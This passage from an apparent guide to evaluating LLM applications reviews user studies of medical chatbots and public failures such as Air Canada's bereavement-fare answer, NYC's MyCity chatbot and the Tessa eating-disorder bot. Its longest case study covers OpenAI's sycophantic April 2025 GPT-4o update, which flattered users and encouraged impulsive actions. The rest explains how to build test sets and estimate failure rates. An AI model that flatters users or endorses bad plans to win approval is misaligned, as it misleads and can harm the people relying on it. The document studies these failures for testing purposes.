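Most of these differences occur together when a person uses an application. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) measured their combined effect by giving the same medical problems to language models alone and to people using those models.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, each listed the conditions that might explain each scenario, and the researchers merged their lists. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details to mention.

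The researchers recruited 1,298 English-speaking adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected responses until each group had supplied 600. They counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

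For comparison, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final response | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
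| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as no better than the control group, but in the detailed results the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition, a statistically significant difference. Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The experiment supports this for naming conditions, but it found no significant difference between the groups in deciding where to go for help.

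Participants knew they weren't ill, so the experiment also left out the stress of a real emergency. They named only 1.33 conditions on average. Since one match was enough for an answer to count as correct, a longer list was more likely to be right, and some of the gap between models and people may reflect people's shorter lists.

### Where the right answers were lost

Information was first lost when participants described their symptoms to the model. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant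 condition in 65.7% of all its conversations with participants, 29 percentage points less often than when it had the full scenario.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final responses. In the GPT-4o group, participants took up the right suggestion in at most 53% of the conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, even assuming that every correct final response came from one of those conversations. Participants had little to help them choose. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants put in their final responses, 38.7% were on the list, only a slightly higher share than among the models' suggestions.

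The models also made mistakes during the conversations. Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent the other to emergency care. Only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. That difference is medically important, but the first patient also needed urgent help, and the model could have asked how the headache began. In two other conversations, a model focused its answer on a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". The returns assistant could make the same mistake when a customer pastes in a courier's email, which would contain many incidental terms.

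Participants did things that few testers would imitate. Several asked mostly narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One deliberately held back information and later used it to check the model's suggestions. Another noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered the conversation to a correct conclusion.

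### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first was MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the approximate pass mark of 60%. The scores had little relation to how well people did with the same model on the same condition. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

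The second was a simulated patient. GPT-4o received a scenario, played a patient without medical knowledge and consulted one of the three models, ten times for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. Their answers were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they were either always right or always wrong about the course of action, while human results varied.

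The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. If it had predicted human results perfectly, human accuracy would have risen by one percentage point for each extra point of simulated accuracy. For the course of action, it rose by 0.33 points for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, all three figures were zero or negative. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model (the Command R+ figure for naming conditions was −0.01, give or take 0.51), so they don't rule out a modest relationship. Even so, a team could not have relied on the simulation to find the scenarios in which its users would fail.

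Artificial tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera objected that the test forced the product to pick a letter from A to D and discouraged it from asking questions. When they tested five newer models on 17 scenarios, accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with messages written like a patient's.

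The effect was much larger in one asthma case. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 gave the right level of urgency in four of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but both recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when they could answer freely. Two Claude models were right every time in either format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models outside the ChatGPT Health product, using single messages that language models had written under a clinician's direction. Their results undermine the 51.6% figure as an estimate for real use but don't establish the true one, since no patient took part.

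### Newer models and guided conversations

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now far behind the best available. Newer models probably give better answers when they have all the facts, but they still make serious mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems, without involving any users. All three sometimes recommended too little urgency or made major safety errors.

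A better model also won't necessarily close the gap between the model alone and the model with a user. Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, come closest to testing this with real patients. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version had instructions only to stay on health topics, so the user led the conversation. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led version. A list counted as accurate if its five or fewer conditions included the diagnosis the user had received from a healthcare provider.

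That result fits the first loss in the Oxford experiment, since the versions that collected more facts gave better answers. It also shows that a team can reduce the loss by changing its instructions without changing the model. The study did not test the second loss, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list rather than what users concluded from it. They could also check accuracy only for the minority of users who reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

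*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health App. One had minimal instructions, and the other two guided users through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe. Users of the guided versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. But people who feel prepared may still make the wrong decision. Participants in the Oxford experiment were often wrong even after conversations that had contained the right answer.

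The user's own knowledge also matters. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with access to a language model chose the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge a list of suggestions, which may explain much of the contrast with the general public, although the cases and the task also differed. People who test their own product have a similar advantage. The returns team knows which details to give the assistant and will notice the useful sentence in a long reply.

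### Failures of the model and failures of the exchange

A team needs to separate faults in the model or its setup from faults in the conversation, because they need different fixes. Suppose a customer tries to return a faulty jacket after 30 days and the assistant refuses, although the shop still takes back faulty goods then. The team can put every relevant fact into one message and run it several times. If the assistant still refuses, the fault lies with the model or with the instructions and documents it received, and asking the customer more questions won't help. If it now accepts the return, the fault probably lies in the conversation. The trace may show that the customer never mentioned the broken zip and the assistant never asked. Or the assistant may have explained the exception for faulty goods in its fourth paragraph, after the customer had stopped reading.

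In the Oxford experiment, the same comparison separates the models' own errors from those that arose in conversation with users. When naming conditions, the models alone failed in only about 5% of cases and the people using them failed in more than 65%, so nearly all of those failures arose in the conversation. When choosing a course of action, the models alone were already wrong in 43.7% of cases. Adding a person raised the figure to more than 55%, though the increase was not statistically significant for Llama 3. A better interview would have helped people name their condition, but many would still have received poor advice about where to go.

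Deciding what went wrong in a conversation takes judgement. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters used a scale designed for doctors' conversational skills to assess some of the longest conversations from the Oxford experiment. When a model failed to respond to a participant, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other marked it as hostile behaviour. The returns team can expect similar disagreements over its own traces.

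## Failures that users found after launch

Users of launched applications have acted on wrong answers in real situations, whereas the participants in the Oxford experiment only imagined that they were ill. A few of these cases left a public record of what the user typed. Less often, the record also covers what the company had tested beforehand.

### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and put in a claim, but the airline didn't accept claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct rule.

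In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers and that Moffatt, the customer, could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

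Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it may have been rule-based, choosing pre-written replies by keyword. The ruling contains nothing about testing before launch. A tester could have found the fault with one prompt by comparing the answer with the linked page, but one who read only the answer would have seen a polite, specific reply with a helpful link. About three months after the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The ruling doesn't give the date of any correction.

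The Air Canada case came up at a panel in New York in March 2024, where officials were praising the city's own chatbot for business owners. "That can't happen to government," said Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, according to a recording obtained by the local newsroom THE CITY (2024). On 29 March, The Markup published *NYC’s AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024). The chatbot had told its reporters that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The first two are illegal in New York, and the third is illegal except in rare circumstances.

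Matthew Fraser, New York City's chief technology officer, told a council hearing that the MyCity chatbot first ran on the language model GPT-3.5 and later on GPT-4, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). The city launched the chatbot in October 2023, and the launch notice from the City of New York (2023) described it as still in beta. The reporters had asked it plain questions about the subjects it was meant to cover.

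Only part of the city's testing before launch is on record. In citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024), Fraser described "a substantial amount of in house testing" and "sentiment testing", in which members of the public used the chatbot and said how they felt about its look and feel. He said the feedback had been largely positive. A month later, a council member asked another official, Alex Foard, what testing had been done to ensure accuracy. Foard said he would have to ask the team, but he understood that the user experience was "generally quite positive" (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024).

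Good sentiment is weak evidence here. A business owner who asks whether she may refuse cash doesn't know the answer, so she will probably be as pleased with a clear wrong reply as with a clear right one. A better test would have been a list of such questions with answers confirmed by the city's lawyers, each asked several times. The repeats matter because when the reporters put one reader's question to the chatbot twice in identical words, THE CITY reported, both replies differed drastically from the one the reader had received. (The city may have been changing the chatbot at the time.)

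The city added more prominent disclaimers within days, improved some answers, limited which questions the chatbot would answer, and moved it to GPT-4 that summer. At the hearing in September, a council member said that people had received inaccurate information about permits as recently as the previous week. The chatbot stayed online until early February 2026, 22 months after the first report. By then a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and proposed cutting it to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

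Other cities have had similar trouble. Route Fifty (2026), a publication about state and local government, tried chatbots in Denver, Winter Haven and Atlanta. Atlanta's chatbot responded to questions about police accountability with forms for changing an address with the Municipal Court. Route Fifty concludes that nobody had tested it with the questions residents ask. That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on the bad answers rather than any record of the testing, and the city could have tried such questions and still missed the fault.

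### A tested chatbot that changed afterwards

Tessa, a chatbot offered by the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), started with much better testing. Psychologists designed it as a programme of eight conversations for women at risk of an eating disorder, and wrote its replies in advance. Every month for six months, the team read transcripts of its conversations, covering up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users in total (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). The most common fault was that Tessa responded badly to comments the team had not anticipated. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

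The team replaced such replies with more neutral ones. From 10 March 2020 onwards, after many of the changes, the team reviewed about half of the comments, 26,305 lines, and found only a few minor errors. The reading took no more than 60 hours in total, which is little time for so thorough a check. A trial with more than 700 volunteers also suggested that the programme reduced eating disorders in the short term, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice*.

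In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI feature that composed new answers to users' questions. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass says the change was part of NEDA's contract, while NEDA says that nobody told it about the change and that it would not have agreed. In a statement to Cheddar News, NEDA said the arrangement had left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

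In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant on eating disorders who had suffered from one herself, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It listed some ideas, including resources for healthy eating habits. When she asked for details, it gave her a daily calorie limit and a weekly weight-loss target. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder, though it might be harmless to many people. NEDA took Tessa down less than 24 hours after receiving screenshots from Maxwell.

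That was a quick response to her complaint, but the problem had come up before. In October 2022 the head of another charity had sent NEDA screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones, and early in 2023 the new feature gave an answer that broke NEDA's guidelines. Both answers were soon corrected, but Michigan Public mentions no wider search for others like them.

*Ethical Challenges* disputes that Tessa was ever truly rule-based.

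The article, *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, notes that Tessa included an algorithm for adjusting its replies to the user, and cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence. But Chan and colleagues present that reply as a fixed one that Tessa sent whatever the user had written. They describe the algorithm, which judged whether a comment was positive or negative, as part of the remedy. The algorithm chose among replies that people had written, whereas the 2022 feature composed its own.

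The audience had also changed. The researchers referred people who screened positive for an eating disorder to other help, whereas NEDA was promoting Tessa to people struggling with eating disorders while closing its helpline. Rerunning the old conversations after the 2022 upgrade might not have been enough, because the new feature answered questions the script had never covered. Someone like Maxwell would have had to ask the new version open-ended questions before it reached users, and Cass would have had to tell NEDA that there was a new version to test.

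### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, far more extensively than New York seems to have tested its chatbot. Even so, the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The report explains in unusual detail how the company came to release the update.

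OpenAI first ran the new version on stored test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It then ran safety tests, mostly about harm by malicious users but also about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Next, experienced staff spent a lot of time talking to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. It compared their reactions with those of users on the old version, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product.

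Results on the stored tests were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. No launch test tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance but had not yet turned that research into launch tests. It decided to launch because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease.

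The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the release began.

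The restored version was also sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that chief executive Sam Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates for the sycophancy, which included the March version that OpenAI had just restored.

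### Why users' approval misled OpenAI

The way OpenAI trains its models partly explains the failure. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several scores, called reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

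A small calculation with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose a user describes a plan to spend her savings on the cereal café. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the click signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the click signal has weight $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, the totals are

$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.4w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.5 + 0.4w$$

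With $w = 0.25$ the honest answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and with $w = 0.5$ it loses by the same scores. The ranking switches at $w = 0.375$. Neither signal has to be faulty for this to happen, since users do click on answers they like. OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual weights, and it names better memory and fresher data as other changes that may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the company needed a test of the combined changes that could detect flattery.

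The A/B test couldn't distinguish flattery from real improvement, because it used much the same measure as the training. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then checked whether users approved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily, but either flattery or improvement could explain that. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same thing more precisely. In its first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Such feedback can miss later harm. The owner of the cereal café might click thumbs-up today and lose her savings next year, after the feedback has been collected.

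A direct test is not hard to design. A team can collect messages in which users describe bad plans or mistaken beliefs, give them to both versions and count how often each one endorses the user. It can also present the same plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, since a kinder verdict on the user's own plan is a sign of flattery. The team also needs a fixed standard, because a comparison with the March version would have missed the flattery already present in that version. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

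### Hands-on judgement against the metrics

This episode is a strong argument for trying a product and trusting one's impression of it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on this kind of training, estimates in his newsletter post *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release. The testers sensed a fault that the other measurements had missed. A person talking with the model can notice problems that nobody thought to measure in advance.

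Lambert quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, as saying that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, typically because the company is measuring the wrong thing. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's own, the developer Simon Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

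All of this is consistent with the arithmetic of small samples. A change in the model's whole manner affects a large share of conversations, so a few dozen tries are enough to notice it. The testers were also better placed than the three people behind the returns assistant, because they were experienced designers of model behaviour who knew the Model Spec thoroughly and were judging a new version of something they knew well.

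OpenAI accepted the criticism and promised to give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in launch decisions. It also promised to block launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good, and planned an optional early phase in which volunteers could try some versions and comment on them before release.

But "slightly off" is a vague warning. OpenAI says that hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy, partly because some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone had asked them to look for sycophancy. However, a member of the team that ran the vibe check told the New York Times that the team had found the new version off, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, the warning was much more specific than OpenAI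 implies, and the main failure was in the decision to launch rather than in the testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave the quantitative results more weight than the testers' concerns.

It is also unclear how often such warnings are right. People remember the update that testers rightly doubted, but judging how far to trust testers also requires counting the updates that felt wrong but turned out fine and those that felt fine but later caused trouble. OpenAI's account gives neither number. Lambert writes that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to work out what is off about them. A company that blocked a release whenever a tester felt vaguely uneasy might release very little.

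A sensible rule would be to treat testers' discomfort as a reason to delay the launch and investigate. The testers could save the conversations that bothered them and try to describe what the replies have in common. The team could then count how often that feature appears in the old and new versions. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, it might well have had a rough sycophancy test before the launch instead of after it.

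### Harm in long conversations

A slower failure continued after the rollback. During 2025 some users spent many hours a day with ChatGPT and developed delusions or fell into despair. An early sign came in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

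OpenAI had tested answers about suicide before launching its models. In August, after the parents of a teenager who had died sued the company, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A test that sends the model one alarming message can't detect this problem. The team would need test conversations of perhaps a hundred turns, in which a simulated user gradually becomes more distressed or deluded, and would have to judge the late replies as well as the early ones.

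OpenAI had some warning from a month-long study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in late 2024. In the study, 981 people used ChatGPT daily, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, but it did give OpenAI a reason to look for problems among heavy users.

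OpenAI took at least five months from the first emails to correct the problem. In August it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and it released a further update in October. A Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o found GPT-5 much better at recognising mental health problems, but said that it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. Users' approval again diverged from their welfare, as some disliked the safer model and called it colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

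### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Reporters found fifty cases among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, but this doesn't give a failure rate because they could have missed others. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. This isn't a failure rate either, because it includes everyone who showed such signs, whether ChatGPT made them worse, helped them or had no effect.

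The number of failures that become public depends on three quantities. If an application has $N$ conversations, a failure rate $p$, and a share $r$ of its failures reach the public, the expected number of public incidents is

$$N \times p \times r$$

News reports give a rough idea of the product but very little information about $p$. Suppose one failure in 10,000 becomes public. The returns assistant, with 50,000 conversations a month and a failure rate of 4.8%, would then cause about three public incidents a year. A much bigger application with 5 million conversations a month and a failure rate of 0.1% would cause six, twice as many, although its failure rate is 48 times lower.

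The share $r$ also varies widely. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a claim of $880 for more than a year. Maxwell recognised bad advice because she worked in the field. A New York café owner who kept part of her staff's tips on the chatbot's advice might never learn that the advice was wrong. Reporters choose questions that are likely to expose a fault, so the share of wrong answers they receive can't be used to estimate the share that ordinary users receive. Incident databases have the same problems, because counting entries such as the OECD's *NYC MyCity Chatbot Gives Dangerous, Illegal Advice to Businesses* (2024) means counting press coverage. A shop that has seen no bad headlines about its assistant has therefore learned very little about how often the assistant fails.

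More than 19,000 people had used New York's chatbot by September 2024, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Launch and features of the MyCity business portal* (2024). Fraser told the council that his office had reviewed every instance of a user asking one of the questions in the press reports, and had found few bad answers beyond those reported. He gave no figures, and the review covered only questions that reporters had already shown to be a problem. The city could have estimated the failure rate across all questions by drawing a few hundred conversations at random and having someone who knew its business rules check the answers.

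## Building a test set before there are users

New York could have drawn conversations at random from its chatbot's log, but a shop that hasn't launched its assistant has no log. Its team must write test cases or take them from messages customers have sent the shop through other channels.

### From customers' goals to test messages

The team can start by listing what customers want, who they are and what makes a conversation difficult. For the returns assistant, the lists might be:

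- Goals: return an item, exchange it, chase a refund, cancel a return, report a fault, ask about the rules.
- Customers: a regular, a first-time buyer, someone returning a present, a Spanish speaker, someone writing for an elderly parent.
- Difficulties: none, no order number, two requests in one message, a wrong belief about the rules, a pasted email, a missed deadline, anger or grief.

*AI Evals* calls these lists dimensions and recommends choosing them based on where the team expects failures. A team that doesn't know where to expect failures should first use the application heavily, or ask friends to.

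Next the team collects real wording. The shop has years of emails to its support staff, which show how customers spell, what they leave out and what else they bring up. Searches on its help pages show the terms customers use, such as "gift return no receipt". Neither source is a fair sample of future traffic, because customers who returned an item through the old web form or gave up never emailed. A few pilot users can add messages written to a chatbot, which may differ from emails to a person.

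The team should remove personal details before storing these messages. *AI Evals* warns that redaction software misses some details, and that editing can remove the behaviour the team wanted to test. If a customer mistyped an order number, the made-up replacement should contain the same kind of mistake.

Real messages won't cover every combination. The lists above allow 6 × 5 × 7 = 210 combinations, and the support inbox may contain no Spanish speaker who wants to exchange a present and has no order number. *AI Evals* suggests writing 20 combinations by hand, then having a language model propose more. In a separate prompt, the model turns each combination into a message. Asking a model for test queries without these steps produces generic, repetitive ones. The team can also list all 210 combinations and delete the impossible ones, which keeps rare cases that a model tends to miss when it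 chooses the combinations itself.

Some problems don't need a test yet. If the assistant's instructions don't mention presents, the team should add a rule about them before generating 30 messages about presents.

### When generated messages mislead

Generated messages are good enough for finding a first batch of failures and for testing a known fault that rarely comes up. For example, the team can use them to test whether the assistant counts the 30 days from delivery, because that depends on the date in the message and hardly at all on its style.

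Model-written messages are much less reliable as imitations of customers. *AutoSim* (2026), a paper on testing conversational search, reports that a model asked to play a search user wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Longer messages usually contain more of what the assistant needs, so a test set full of them will probably make the assistant look better than it is. Showing the model a few real support emails to copy may help, but somebody should still compare its messages with the real ones.

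*AI Evals* lists other cases where generated data can mislead: specialised documents such as legal filings and medical records, dialects and languages with little written material, groups of users whom models tend to misrepresent, and subjects where the team can't tell whether an example is realistic. The Spanish messages are a risk for the returns team if none of its three members reads Spanish. The team also can't use generated messages to measure how common a failure is, because it decided how many of each kind to generate.

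### Writing the pass conditions

Each case needs a condition that separates a pass from a failure. Four of the shop's might look like this:

| Situation | Opening message | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Regular customer, nothing missing | "Blue jacket from order 4417 is too small, I'd like to return it" | One return label, for that jacket, and no other change to the order |
| Present, no order number | "got a scarf from my aunt, can i bring it back" | Asks for something that identifies the order; reveals nothing about the aunt's account |
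| Spanish speaker, final-sale bag | "Quiero que me devuelvan el dinero del bolso" | Replies in Spanish, explains the final-sale rule, issues no refund |
| Pasted courier email, sent 33 days ago, delivered 28 days ago | "see below, want to return both" | Counts from delivery and creates labels for both items |

Code can check some of these conditions by looking at the order records. For an assistant that manages contacts, *AI Evals* recommends asking it to create a contact and then checking that the database contains exactly one matching entry. A person or a grader has to judge other conditions, such as whether the assistant explained a rule clearly.

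Husain and Shankar advise teams to write such checks for errors they have found rather than errors they imagine, because reading real outputs changes people's idea of a good answer, an effect they call criteria drift. A detailed checklist can also keep reviewers from noticing anything that isn't on it. Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints that are clear from the start. The shop's return rules fit this exception, so the team can write those conditions first. It should wait to write conditions about tone or length until it has read some answers, and it should also read some of the passing answers in full.

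The conditions can also be wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers in the simulated shop and airline of τ-bench, which automatically checks each conversation by comparing the final database with one expected result. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from users who were happy with a wrong answer. But an automatic check can also reject a valid solution that its author didn't think of, so somebody should read the trace before recording a failure.

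### Repeated runs and the regression set

The team then runs each case several times, since a single run can miss an intermittent fault. The repeats don't count as extra cases, so the team should estimate the failure rate from the first run of each case alone, and investigate any failure in the other runs.

Once someone has confirmed a failure from its trace, the team adds the case to the regression set. *AI Evals* expects a purpose-built set to grow to 100 cases or more, covering important workflows as well as past failures. Cases the assistant already handles well matter because a fix can break them. If the team tells the assistant to always ask for the order number, it may start asking customers who have already given it. The team can also rerun the set when it wants to change models. The imaginary team in the Chrome for Developers guide can't tell whether a newer model would improve its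 mottos or make them worse, because it has no tests to rerun.

The team chose many of the cases in the regression set because the application had failed on them, so the set's pass rate does not estimate how often the application will succeed in real use. The other cases also become less useful as a sample if developers keep adjusting the instructions until those cases pass. The team could hide a third of its cases from the developers and run them only before a launch decision.

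### Estimating the failure rate from 200 cases

Suppose the returns team has 200 cases, divided among the three input groups used earlier. It can't write messages that it hasn't foreseen, so the cases for the third group come from support emails, search logs and pilot users, and are messages that surprised the team when it read them. The results (again invented) are:

| Input group | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Assumed share of traffic | Contribution to overall rate |
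|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 70% | 1.2 points |
| Incomplete or mixed requests | 70 | 6 | 8.6% | 20% | 1.7 points |
| Inputs nobody foresaw | 70 | 17 | 24.3% | 10% | 2.4 points |
| All | 200 | 24 | | 100% | 5.3 points |

Dividing 24 failures by 200 cases gives 12%, which is far too high because the test set contains many more difficult messages than traffic does. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives 5.3%. The standard error, which measures how much this estimate would typically vary if the team drew new cases of the same kinds, is

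$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

where $w_k$ is a group's share of traffic, $p_k$ its measured failure rate and $n_k$ its number of cases. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 2.5% to 8%.

The estimate depends heavily on the one plain request that failed. If two had failed, the overall rate would be 6.5%. Dividing the 200 cases in proportion to traffic, with 140 plain requests, 40 incomplete or mixed ones and 20 unforeseen ones, would not make the estimate more precise. At the same failure rates, the standard error would be slightly worse, at 1.5 points. The team would also find only about 11 failures to repair instead of 24, because it would be testing fewer of the difficult messages.

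The traffic shares are still guesses. If the third group makes up 20% of traffic and plain requests 60%, the estimate rises from 5.3% to 7.6%, or about 1,100 more failed conversations a month. That change is larger than the standard error, and writing more test cases wouldn't reduce it. The team could sort 300 randomly chosen support emails into the three groups, which would measure a share near 10% to within about 3.5 percentage points. But support emails probably contain too many difficult requests, so the team should repeat the calculation with several plausible sets of shares and report the range.

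The standard error is also valid only if the cases in each group are a random sample of what such customers will send. If the generated messages are clearer than real ones, or if customers write things that appear in none of the team's sources, the true failure rate could be well outside the range.

### Simulated users

A stored message tests only the assistant's first reply. A simulated user can continue the conversation, for example by answering when the assistant asks which aunt bought the scarf. It receives a description of the customer's goal and circumstances, usually with an instruction to reveal the facts gradually. It writes the first message, then responds to each of the assistant's replies until it ends the conversation or reaches a message limit. The team can then check the order records as before.

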